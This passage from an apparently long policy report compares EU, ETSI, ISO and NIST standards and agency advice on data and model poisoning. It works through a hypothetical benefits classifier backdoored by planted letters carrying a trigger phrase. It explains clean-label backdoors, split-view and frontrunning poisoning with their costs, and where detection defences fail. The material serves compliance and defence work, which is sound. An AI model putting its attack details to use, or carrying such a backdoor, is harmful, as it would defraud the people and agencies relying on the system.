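CEN and CENELEC are late with the standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked for them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. It then extended the deadline to August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that too.

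The public enquiry on prEN 18282 closed in mid-July 2026. Lithuania's standards body, which collected comments on the CEN-CENELEC draft from 15 May to 14 July, recorded none. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the overall result. European Parliament Research reports that only the quality management standard, EN 18286, had been published by October and that the rest were still in development. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), dated 2 December, describes EN 18286 as the first standard the Commission has cited for the AI Act. EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, so it does not help a supplier show compliance with Article 15(5).

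The catalogue entry for prEN 18282 lists 12 January 2027 as its publication date. That date can be roughly checked against the timeline of EN 18286. In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC expected the enquiry on EN 18286 to begin within weeks, and the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If prEN 18282 also takes a little under a year from enquiry to legal effect, it would take effect in the spring of 2027, before the first high-risk duties apply on 2 December 2027. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so a longer delay might force the Commission to extend it, as it did in 2025.

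If CEN and CENELEC use their fast-track measure and skip the formal vote on prEN 18282, they will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. The first edition could therefore still contain any weakness that a national body pointed out in the poisoning clauses. The Lithuanian record lists a formal vote as the next stage after the enquiry, so the draft may still go through the slower procedure.

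Suppliers must meet the high-risk duties on time even if the standard is late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of these duties to the availability of standards and other support, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), but the final Omnibus dropped the link. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that lawmakers chose fixed dates and advises companies not to count on another extension. If prEN 18282 is not ready by December 2027, the supplier of the benefits classifier must comply with Article 15(5) without it.

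### From circumstances to measures

The contents list, introduction, scope and many of the definitions in prEN 18282 are free to read. For clauses 5 to 12, which contain the requirements, only the headings and page numbers are free. The German standards body DIN sells the full CEN-CENELEC draft from €149.80.

The draft's definitions link those headings. A threat exploits a vulnerability in the system or its supporting infrastructure. The resulting risk combines the size of the possible loss with its probability. A measure is a technical or organisational action that addresses the risk. The table applies these terms to the benefits classifier, using illustrative examples that do not come from the draft.

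| Clause | Heading, shortened | What the benefits supplier might write |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Relevant circumstances | The classifier learns from letters sent by the public and decides which applications to pay. |
| 7 | AI-specific vulnerabilities | Training will pick up any phrase that reliably predicts "routine". |
| 8 | Relevant threats | An applicant plants letters that contain a chosen phrase. |
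| 9 | Relevant risks | Some false claims would be paid; the supplier judges this possible but not common. |
| 10 | Measures | The supplier compares each label with those of similar letters. |
| 11 | Verification and testing | The supplier checks whether that comparison catches planted letters. |
| 12 | Documentation | The supplier records each step for the authorities and adds a summary to the instructions for use. |

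Such a chain lets an outsider spot omissions. If the supplier writes under clause 6 that its letters come from the public but lists no poisoning threat under clause 8, an authority can question the omission without inspecting the model.

However, the supplier writes every step of this chain. Clause 9.3 covers "risk acceptance", so the supplier can decide to accept some risks. A supplier that underestimates the probability of poisoning in clause 9 may conclude that light measures are enough in clause 10. Nobody has reliable figures for how often attackers plant backdoors in commercial classifiers, so an outsider would find it hard to prove the estimate wrong.

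The draft also covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity, such as the protection of servers and networks, to other standards. A supplier could follow prEN 18282 carefully and still leave a server unpatched, and an intruder could use that ordinary weakness to carry out an AI-specific attack by editing the classifier's weights. The draft does not replace the Act's requirements on data governance either, and the Commission has requested a separate standard on the quality of data sets.

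### The clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning

Clause 10.1 covers data poisoning and clause 10.2 covers model poisoning. Each is roughly two to three pages long and has five parts, named after the verbs in Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The Act lists these verbs once, for all attacks together, but a supplier that works through both clauses would at least have to consider all five kinds of measure for both attacks.

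The CEN-CENELEC draft defines "detect" and "control", which the Act does not. Detecting means identifying an attack or attempted attack during training, deployment or operation. Controlling means limiting, containing or managing the consequences over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. For the benefits classifier, a control might be a cap on the amount the system can release without a caseworker, which would limit the loss from an undetected backdoor.

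According to a note to the definition of "detect", detection relies on monitoring, analysis of the system's behaviour, characteristics of the data, or deviations from expected operation. Analysing the data could catch the planted amber letters by their labels, but monitoring would find nothing until the fraudster used the phrase, and a single wrongly paid claim looks much like an ordinary error. The note does not mention examining the model's weights, but it does not rule this out, and a supplier could reasonably add it.

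The draft's definition of model poisoning is wider than the Act's "pre-trained components used in training". It also covers deliberate changes to a model's parameters, architecture or training process. This settles one uncertain case under Article 15(5), in which an intruder swaps the finished classifier's weights on a download server. The swap changes the model's parameters, so it is model poisoning under the draft. It would not count as a "model flaw", which the draft defines as a weakness in design or implementation that exists independently of any outside attack. But the draft's scope clause repeats the Act's narrower phrase, so a supplier could argue that the wider definition does not extend its duties.

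The definition does not specify the attacker, so on its own it could cover a supplier that builds a backdoor into its own product. However, the draft's stated aim of resisting "unauthorized third parties" and its definition of cybersecurity for AI systems, which refers to "malicious third parties", suggest that such a supplier is not covered.

The public definitions could mislead a supplier because they mention backdoors only in a note under model poisoning, which says that such attacks introduce "hidden behaviour, backdoors, or degraded performance". The amber backdoor comes from poisoned data, which has a separate entry. A supplier that relied on the definitions might search for backdoors in the language model it downloaded but not for one that its own training letters had created. It should therefore check the finished model for backdoors, however an attacker might have introduced them.

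The draft also defines a "model deserialization attack", in which malicious code inside a model file runs when somebody loads the file or runs the model. Anyone who downloads models faces this risk, and people sometimes call this attack a backdoor too. A code scanner can often find the malicious code, but a clean scan is not evidence that the model is free of learned triggers.

### Testing and acceptance criteria

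Clause 11 covers testing, and clause 11.4 is headed "Poisoning resistance testing". The name could describe either of two quite different tests.

The first test is of the supplier's process. The supplier copies its training letters, adds 200 of its own that contain a made-up phrase and have wrong labels, and runs its usual checks. If the checks miss the added letters, the supplier trains a model on data that includes them and measures how often the phrase changes the model's label. The result shows how well the process resists an attack like the simulated one, but not whether the real training letters already contain someone else's phrase.

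The second is a test of the finished model, in which the supplier searches for inputs that wrongly flip the label. This addresses the benefits office's main concern, but the supplier has to guess the phrase. A later section covers how well such searches work.

A supplier could pass the first test while selling a model that contains the amber backdoor. Each test also needs its own acceptance criterion. To use invented numbers, the process test might require the checks to flag at least 95 per cent of the planted letters, and the model test might require that none of 10,000 candidate phrases changes more than 1 per cent of the labels. A buyer would learn little from a report stating "passed poisoning resistance testing" unless it also gave the test the supplier ran and the criterion for passing.

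The contents list suggests how detailed each clause is. Adversarial testing, which uses inputs designed to cause mistakes, has four sub-clauses, including one on what the tester should assume the attacker knows. Poisoning resistance testing has no sub-clauses and takes up less than a page. Clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", also has no sub-clauses and takes up less than a page. It is the only heading on that subject for all types of attack, so there is little room for separate thresholds for each attack and type of system. It is not clear from the public text whether clause 11.9 sets any threshold or leaves that to the supplier.

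If clause 11.9 contains thresholds, or a rule for deriving them, two auditors looking at the same test results should reach the same verdict. If it only requires suppliers to set criteria and justify them, the standard adds little to Article 9 of the Act.

### Do "objective criteria" fit with the draft's opening principles?

According to its scope clause, the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. This wording responds to the Commission's request, which requires harmonised standards to include "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for assessing compliance. But the request adds "where applicable" and also allows specifications based on processes or methods, so a standard made up mostly of required procedures could satisfy it.

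The introduction then softens the claim with four principles. The fourth is that the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, which is compatible with objective criteria. A fire door that passes a 30-minute test has met an objective criterion, though nobody claims it will survive every fire. Similarly, a supplier could meet a fixed detection rate for planted letters without claiming that no backdoor exists. The principle would be a problem only if buyers mistook a pass for a guarantee.

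The third principle says that techniques are not equally mature for every type of system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the supplier can use alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation. This could undermine the objective criteria, depending on what they apply to.

If they apply to the goal, the two fit together. The supplier of the benefits classifier could replace one method of finding planted letters with another, and an auditor could hold both to the same detection rate. The scope clause supports this reading because it refers to whether a given solution "adequately achieves" a goal. The Commission's request also describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", which suggests that the result matters more than the technique.

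If the criteria apply to particular techniques, a supplier that chooses an alternative does not have to meet them, and an auditor can assess only its written justification. Suppose the benefits supplier argues that it cannot reasonably search a downloaded language model for triggers, and instead has caseworkers review a sample of automatic payments. That is a sensible way to limit the damage, but it does not detect anything in the model. The public text does not specify whether a measure that controls an attack can replace one that detects it, so an auditor would have to decide.

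Suppliers would have most reason to use the third principle for backdoors. Methods for checking labels or recording changes to data are well established, so a supplier would struggle to call them unattainable, but searching a large model for an unknown trigger is still mainly a subject of research. The Commission's definition of "state of the art" refers to consolidated findings that are "accepted as good practice". A promising detector in a recent paper would not ordinarily meet that description, so a supplier could leave it out without falling below the standard.

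So the objective criteria are likely to have the most force for the handling of training data and the least for hidden triggers in the finished model. Under the third principle, though, a supplier that takes the alternative route must explain why in writing. An authority can ask an expert whether the technique really was out of reach and reject the explanation. The written reasons also make it harder for a supplier to claim later that it never considered the problem.

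### Who can read the standard

A buyer who wants to know what "complies with prEN 18282" means currently has to pay to read the draft. That may change once the standard is final. In its request, the Commission cites a judgment of 5 March 2024 in which the EU Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and accepts that people may request access to the AI standards under EU transparency law. The judgment is about harmonised standards, so it does not obviously help people who want to read a draft while it can still change.

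The drafting process has also drawn a complaint to the European Ombudsman, from an organisation that had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the committee that writes the AI standards. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request came more than four months after the enquiry on prEN 18282 closed.

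### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI published EN 304 223 in January 2026, building on the UK government's voluntary code of practice on AI security. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* describes it as a set of baseline requirements for an AI system's design, deployment, maintenance and end of life, and notes that national standards bodies approved it. The standard is not limited to high-risk systems or to Europe. The supplier or the insurer could therefore choose to apply it to the insurer's claims classifier, which probably falls outside the Act's high-risk rules.

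EN 304 223 has no special status under the AI Act, although a buyer might assume otherwise because the letters "EN" mark it as a European Standard. The Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards only to CEN and CENELEC. They must report on how they have taken ETSI's work into account "as appropriate", but this gives the ETSI standard no legal effect. A supplier can cite EN 304 223 as evidence that it took security seriously, and an authority may find that persuasive, but this creates no legal presumption that the supplier has met Article 15(5).

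The two standards are not formally linked either. The CEN-CENELEC draft, prEN 18282, lists no other standards that a user must apply, so a supplier could follow it without reading EN 304 223. In practice, a supplier could also follow EN 304 223 without the draft, since ETSI published its standard four months before the draft went out for comment. A supplier that wants both a general security baseline and a presumption of conformity under the Act will probably have to work with both documents and check for itself where they overlap.

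### ISO/IEC 27090

CEN-CENELEC cited ISO/IEC 27090 as a draft international standard, the stage at which national bodies vote on a complete text, when prEN 18282 went out for enquiry in May 2026. So far, ISO/IEC 27090 has influenced the European rules mainly through its definition of data poisoning, which CEN and CENELEC adopted with small changes.

The draft European standard lists those changes, so a reader can work out which ideas came from ISO and IEC. The extension of data poisoning to data used during inference or retrieval is not listed, so it evidently comes from the international draft. CEN and CENELEC altered the phrase about the attacker's purpose. The international version says the attacker manipulates training data "to affect the AI system's behaviour", which the European version changes to "affecting the AI system's behaviour".

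The difference in wording may have been only a matter of style, but it could change what counts as data poisoning. Suppose the supplier's label check removes the 200 amber letters before training. The attacker meant to change the model's behaviour, but it never changed. This is data poisoning under the international wording but arguably only an attempt under the European one. A supplier that logs poisoning incidents should record such attempts anyway, because the draft's definition of "detect" includes them.

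Once finished, ISO/IEC 27090 would give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only through a European standard that adopts its contents and that the Commission has cited. The Commission allows CEN and CENELEC to base a harmonised standard on an international one only if the international standard is compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and requirements.

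## What does NIST say about poisoning and backdoors, and does it ask anything of suppliers?

NIST's guidance on poisoning and backdoors is voluntary, so suppliers have to follow it only if a law, an agency or a contract requires it. NIST's main work on the subject, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks and reviews defences. Its recommendations for suppliers are in a secure development profile for generative AI, a draft cybersecurity profile for AI, and an unfinished set of security controls for AI systems.

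### A vocabulary for other standards

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025), by Vassilev and colleagues, provides a taxonomy and terminology for the writers of other standards and practice guides. According to a footnote, it creates no legal requirement and no legal defence, so a supplier accused of selling a backdoored classifier could not clear itself by citing the document alone. It also makes no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use, so an authority would not find a minimum detection rate for planted letters in it.

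The March 2025 edition is still the latest final version, but Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. According to a bulletin from NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, which can take actions as well as produce text, and has a new index for them. Its purpose is still to inform other standards. The draft uses "SI" where the 2025 edition uses "AI" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

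### Four kinds of poisoning attack

The taxonomy divides poisoning of predictive models, such as classifiers, into four kinds and gives each attack an index number. The examples below apply each kind to the benefits classifier.

| Kind of attack | What happens to the benefits classifier | Index number |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | It sorts letters so badly that the office cannot use it. | NISTAML.012, .013 |
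| Targeted poisoning | It pays one chosen applicant, or one chosen group, without any trigger. | NISTAML.024 |
| Backdoor poisoning | It pays any application that contains "per the amber schedule". | NISTAML.023, or .021 if the planted letters have correct labels |
| Model poisoning | Somebody changes the model directly, for any of these purposes. | NISTAML.011, .026, .051 |

Model poisoning has three numbers because the index groups attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. The number .011 covers attacks meant to make the model useless, .026 covers attacks meant to produce wrong outputs, and .051 covers attacks through the supply chain. A supplier that claims to have dealt with "model poisoning" could mean any of these, so a buyer can ask which number it means. In June 2025 Vassilev and colleagues added a note to the publication page about an error on the page where the index begins, so a buyer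 who writes a number into a contract should check it against the correction.

A search for triggers would miss targeted poisoning, which uses none. For example, an attacker might want the classifier to approve every application from one housing estate. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attack on a group like this needs little knowledge of the model and a number of poisoned examples proportional to the size of the group. They call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite a proof that no general defence against attacks on groups is possible. The remaining defences are to limit access to the training data, check the data, and record its origin.

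### The verdicts on defences

Vassilev and colleagues sort defences against backdoors into four classes. They find limitations in these defences and conclude that researchers still have to design strong ones that avoid those limitations.

Data sanitisation removes suspicious examples before training. One method, Activation Clustering, groups the training examples by how a model represents them internally, on the theory that poisoned examples will form their own group. Such methods work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. The 200 amber letters are only 0.4 per cent of the classifier's 50,000. Vassilev and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Activation Clustering and a related method failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. The patient fraudster's attack is also a clean-label backdoor.

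A newer method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, then finds and removes the examples responsible for it. That assumption may well hold for the amber letters, since the phrase predicts "routine" perfectly, but an attacker who knew about the defence could plant a weaker pattern.

Trigger reconstruction tries to recover the trigger from the finished model. Neural Cleanse, the first such method, uses optimisation to find the pattern most likely to make the model misclassify its test examples. These methods generally rely on the trigger having a fixed form and place, like a sticker in the corner of an image. But a fraudster can put "per the amber schedule" in any paragraph, and other attackers use a trigger that changes with the input or depends on its meaning. Vassilev and colleagues expect both kinds to be difficult for trigger reconstruction and model inspection.

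Model inspection checks a finished model for signs of poisoning before anyone uses it. One method is to train a second model to tell backdoored models from clean ones. This approach works for images, speech, tables and text, but the tester first has to train thousands of example models, which would be expensive for a firm that sells a letter classifier. If an inspection finds a backdoor, the supplier can try to repair the model by deleting parts of it or training it further.

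Certified defences, such as the voting schemes mentioned earlier, come with a mathematical bound. Vassilev and colleagues describe several, including one for image and text models that learn a task from a few examples. They do not single out certified defences for criticism, but they note that most of the defences on their full list are for triggers with a fixed pattern and for image classifiers built on convolutional networks, an older design than today's language models. The benefits classifier is a language model that reads letters, so a test report that names one of these methods is weak evidence unless the supplier also shows that the method works on models like its own.

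NIST is more pessimistic about model poisoning. Most research on it concerns federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. The server can try to exclude malicious updates, but a motivated attacker can design updates that pass the filter. If the attacker controls the training code itself, the supplier or buyer would need some way to verify the whole training process. Cryptographic methods might help, but training is hard to verify because it involves random choices. Vassilev and colleagues call the design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning a "critical open problem". The insurer would face this problem if its own supplier were dishonest.

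NIST also describes poison forensics, which is used when a defence fails and traces a discovered attack back to the training examples responsible. This works only if the supplier has kept the training data.

### Generative AI and its supply chain

Vassilev and colleagues treat poisoning of generative models as a supply-chain problem. Their advice is largely the same as for classifiers, with some added measures.

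Some training data is distributed as lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace the pages. The publisher of a list can include a hash of each page so that developers can detect a replacement. Developers can also filter the data, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned text in a very large collection may be very difficult.

NIST considers ordinary vulnerability scanning of other companies' models useful against some supply-chain risks but not enough to find weaknesses introduced by model poisoning. Proposed alternatives include examining a model's internal workings for features that act as backdoors and detecting triggers in inputs while the model is in use.

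They also suggest that buyers treat a model as an untrusted part of a larger system. The benefits office could do this without expertise in backdoors, for instance by capping automatic payments. Unlike most of the other defences, this does not depend on the supplier's honesty.

### How hard is poisoning in practice?

Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process, but they describe three early cases. In 2016, Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay less than a day after its release because users had poisoned it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail so that its spam filter would let later malicious emails through. Attackers also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files,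 which then misclassified the family.

In all three cases the system kept learning from new input after its release. A supplier that retrains the benefits classifier every month on letters from the public gives attackers the same opportunity.

The taxonomy is less reassuring on generative AI. Its authors say there that poisoning may be practical, since it can take a relatively small portion of the training data. The later study by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grows with the dataset, goes further: about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The difference matters most for the largest models. Vassilev and colleagues mention an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. If an attacker had to supply just 0.1 per cent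 of that, it would mean writing

0.001 × 11 trillion = 11 billion tokens,

whereas 250 documents would fit on one modest website.

This result gives developers much less reason to think that the size of their data protects them. The researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, so the result does not show that an attacker's documents would get past a real developer's filters. The older view still partly holds for a private collection like the 50,000 letters, where an outsider has to get each letter through the post and past a clerk.

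### Limits that remain

The last chapter of *Adversarial Machine Learning* covers open challenges, including evaluation, theoretical limits on robustness, and trade-offs between the qualities people want from AI systems. Poisoning defences involve these trade-offs too. Differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much any one example can affect the model, offers some protection against targeted poisoning but may make the model less accurate. A supplier that must declare an accuracy figure to its buyers therefore has a commercial reason not to use it.

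In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal mathematics to AI. NIST presented the proof as support for a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems. On that view, testing before sale would be only the start of a supplier's work, and monitoring would have to continue afterwards, when the buyer often holds the evidence. The supplier of the benefits classifier, for example, may never see the letters or know which payments turned out to be fraudulent.

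### The secure development profile, SP 800-218A

NIST's most direct guidance for suppliers is SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, final version July 2024). It adapts NIST's general framework for secure software development to AI, and it is for companies that produce AI models, companies that build systems on them, and organisations that acquire those systems.

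The tasks that bear most directly on poisoning and provenance are these:

- PW.3.1: analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering, among other problems, before using it to train, test, fine-tune or align a model, and reduce the risks as necessary.
- PW.3.2: track the provenance of that data when it is known, and document which data has no known provenance.
- PS.1.2 and PS.1.3: protect the data, the model's weights and its configuration from unauthorised access and changes.
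- PW.4.4: verify the integrity, provenance and security of models and other components from elsewhere before using them.

The benefits supplier would meet PW.3.1 by running its checks on the 50,000 letters, and PW.4.4 would also require it to check the language model it downloaded. Because PW.3.2 includes the words "when it is known", a supplier that knows nothing about the source of half its letters can still complete the task by recording that it does not know. This demands little of the supplier but helps a buyer, who could ask for the list of data with no known origin and decide whether to accept it.

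The profile sets no detection rate and prescribes no specific test for PW.3.1, so two suppliers could both claim to follow it after checks of very different quality. The evidence is whatever records the supplier's process produces, such as data analysis logs, hashes and provenance files. None of the tasks above specifically calls for a supplier to search its own finished model for unknown triggers, though a supplier could do so in its general testing.

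### The Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a list of security outcomes that any organisation can use, grouped under the functions Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Profiles adapt the list to particular fields, and *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI in three areas: securing AI system components, using AI for cyber defence, and countering attacks that use AI. Poisoning falls mainly under the first area.

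The profile is still at an early stage. NIST published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. A discussion paper for a meeting on 28 April proposed changes to the profile (NIST, 2026). NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists two more sessions in May, one on extending the technical content and one on usability. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reported that NIST planned to release the first full public draft in 2026. As of early December, NIST had apparently not released it.

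A profile is built on outcomes, so it leaves the method to the organisation. Outcome ID.RA-09 in the framework is that the organisation assesses the authenticity and integrity of hardware and software before acquiring and using them. The benefits supplier could pursue this by checking the hash of the language model it downloaded against the one its maker published. This would reveal a swap on the download server but not a backdoor planted by the maker. The framework does not specify what evidence should show that an organisation has reached an outcome.

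### The SP 800-53 control overlays

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which are specific safeguards such as limiting access or scanning for vulnerabilities. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to a particular technology or situation. In an annotated outline from January 2026, NIST (2026) proposed overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, AI agents and AI developers, to be published as a series of reports numbered IR 8605. NIST staff build the overlays by matching the attacks in the taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* to controls in SP 800-53, which is how the taxonomy was meant to be used.

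NIST intended to release drafts of the general and predictive AI volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). As of its last update on 20 October 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, had neither draft, and the January outline was the latest text there. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The volume for developers, IR 8605C, would matter most to suppliers.

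The outline covers organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI. One of its two scenarios is a hiring tool that scans résumés and learns from later interviews and hires. This exposes the tool to text planted by applicants, much as the benefits classifier is exposed to text planted in letters. The table shows the sample controls most relevant to poisoning.

| Control | Advice in the outline | Poisoning attacks cited | In the moderate baseline? |
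|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Give people, services and training pipelines only the access they need. | Data poisoning, model poisoning | Yes |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Include the model, its data pipeline and its software in the recorded configuration. | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning | Yes |
| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning | Yes |
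| SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | Have developers track threats and weaknesses in the model, data sets and tools. | Data poisoning, model poisoning | No |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | Deploy only models that meet the organisation's metrics, which can cover trust in the training data. | None | No |

None of the eleven controls detailed in the outline cites .021 or .023, the index numbers for backdoor poisoning. NIST describes the list as incomplete, and some controls that cite data or model poisoning would also help against backdoors. But if the final version has the same gap, an organisation that used the index to look up backdoor defences would find nothing under those numbers.

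The two controls outside the moderate baseline, the standard set for systems whose failure would do serious harm, come closest to requiring evidence from a supplier. In SP 800-53, SA-11(02) requires the organisation to have the developer produce evidence that meets acceptance criteria, but leaves the criteria blank. SA-15(01) requires the organisation to have the developer set quality metrics at the start and show that the product meets them. An agency buying the classifier could fill the blank in SA-11(02) with a detection rate for planted letters, measured by an independent tester, but the outline leaves it empty. Among the sample controls, NIST suggests a value for such a blank only in RA-05, and that value concerns when to scan.

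For provenance, the outline names SR-04 as a candidate control but gives no advice on applying it to AI. Under SR-04 in the catalogue, an organisation documents, monitors and maintains the provenance of the systems, components and data it specifies. Another candidate, SI-07, covers tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information, and could apply to stored letters or weights.

SP 800-53A, the companion guide to SP 800-53, describes how to check whether a control works. The assessor examines records, interviews staff and tests mechanisms. For SR-04, this could mean picking 100 training letters at random and asking the supplier to show where each came from. That check would reveal missing records, but not necessarily planted letters.

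NIST has also not yet linked the overlays to the secure development profile. A project page from NIST (2025), last updated in January 2026, describes a mapping between SP 800-53 and SP 800-218A as something that would help developers, "resources pending". Until that mapping exists, a supplier that follows SP 800-218A has to work out for itself which of an agency's SP 800-53 controls it has met.

### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

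A NIST document gains legal force when something already binding refers to it. For example, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires US federal agencies to protect their information systems, and a mandatory standard under that law, FIPS 200, directs them to select controls from SP 800-53. The agencies then pass many of those controls on to their contractors. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, describes them doing this through the federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for government use. It also notes that some procurements require NIST's guidance on supply-chain risk, SP 800-161.

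How much a supplier then has to do depends on the wording of the reference. If a federal agency bought the benefits classifier under a contract that required the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, the supplier would have to limit access and scan for vulnerabilities. It would not have to produce the evidence described in SA-11(02), because that control is outside the baseline. If the contract also cited a finished overlay that included SA-11(02), the supplier would have to produce the evidence, and the agency would still have to write the criteria. The AI-specific advice would add few requirements, since nearly all of it is in the discussion that accompanies each control, with phrases such as "organizations consider".

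*Adversarial Machine Learning* contains no requirements, so a contract that only cited it would give a buyer almost nothing to enforce. Its terms can still make a contract more precise. If a clause required the supplier to test for "backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) and clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021)", the supplier could not later claim that it had understood "poisoning" to mean corrupted files.

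Guidance can also have an effect without being cited. KPMG (2026) suggests that the cybersecurity profile for AI, although voluntary, could become a benchmark that regulators and others use to judge whether a company took enough care. If a fraudster exploited a supplier's classifier and the agency sued, the agency's lawyers could point to task PW.3.1, public since July 2024, and ask why the supplier had never checked its letters for poisoning. The supplier could answer that it had no duty to follow the profile, but it would then have to explain what it had done instead.

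## What do the security agencies' advisories ask for?

The security agencies advise organisations that use AI to check where their data and models come from, and to ask suppliers to certify that they know of no compromised data in the training set. The main document is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Suppliers have to follow this advice only if a contract or another rule requires it.

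The NSA and its partners wrote the advisory mainly for organisations that use AI systems in their daily work, including US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. In a press release, the NSA (2025) "encouraged" these organisations to adopt the practices, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* uses the same verb. The advisory affects suppliers mostly through what these organisations ask of them. But much of the advice also suits a company that trains its own models, such as the supplier of the benefits classifier.

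### From incoming letters to a training run

The agencies' advice on handling data follows it from arrival to training. The supplier of the benefits classifier could apply it like this:

1. Before storing the letters, it checks them as far as possible for malicious or inaccurate material, leaves out anything suspicious, and signs the data set digitally.
2. It keeps the letters in a signed, append-only database. If a clerk corrects a label, the corrected letter becomes a new entry, which the clerk signs.
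3. Before each training run, it verifies the database's certificate. If that check fails, it stops the run and audits the whole database for changes.
4. Before each training or fine-tuning run, it uses anomaly detection to look for statistically unusual letters, and cleans the data again.

The signed database and the certificate check would probably expose an intruder who slipped the 200 amber letters into storage. If the letters arrived by post, only the content checks could find them, but each amber letter reads much like any other claim.

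The agencies also recommend two defences for poisoned data that gets through. One is to combine several models so that they outvote a corrupted one. The other is to add more clean data, so that the poisoned examples are outnumbered and the model "forgets" them. Adding clean data looks weak against backdoors, because Souly and colleagues later found that a larger dataset barely raises the number of poisoned documents needed. Another 50,000 ordinary letters would not contradict the pattern planted in the classifier, because none of them contains the phrase. The agencies say the method works only if the poisoned examples are few, but they don't say how few.

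### Split-view poisoning

Much of the advisory covers web data, which reaches the benefits classifier through the language model it was built on. The agencies describe two attacks that Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues devised and measured in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired domains on a dataset's list of web addresses and replaces their content. This works because developers download the content themselves, sometimes years after the curator made the list. An image dataset's list also contains the captions, so the attacker can change the images but not the captions.

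According to the agencies, an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset to poison it effectively for about $1,000, and in some cases for as little as $60. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each dataset they studied, and $1,000 at least 0.1 per cent. In COYO-700M, which lists about 747 million images, 0.01 per cent is roughly 75,000 images.

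The researchers tested whether such a small share matters by training an image model on LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, after replacing 1,000 of the images in their own copy. They tried to make the model misclassify one particular image and succeeded 60 per cent of the time. This targeted poisoning used no trigger, so it does not directly show that an attacker could plant a backdoor for $60. But the researchers cite earlier work in which similarly small shares of poisoned data were enough to plant one.

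The researchers also bought expired domains from ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no poisoned images, and when they searched two datasets for signs that someone else had carried out the attack, they found none. The agencies leave out this finding. They are right to call the attack a viable threat, since it is cheap and needs little skill, but the figures show only what an attacker could do.

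Like NIST, the agencies recommend that curators publish a hash for every item, and they add that the developer's download tool should discard any file that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning as long as the curator is honest and computed the hashes before the attack. It can also discard many harmless images, which the agencies do not mention. Carlini and colleagues compared a set of 3.3 million images from 2018 with a new download in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash, because website owners resize and re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. A developer who followed the advice would have thrown away about 60 per cent of the surviving images. A more tolerant hash would keep them, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

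### Frontrunning poisoning

Frontrunning works on sites that anyone can edit. When developers train models on Wikipedia, they usually use the snapshots it publishes twice a month. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but if a snapshot is taken before they do, the bad edit stays in it permanently.

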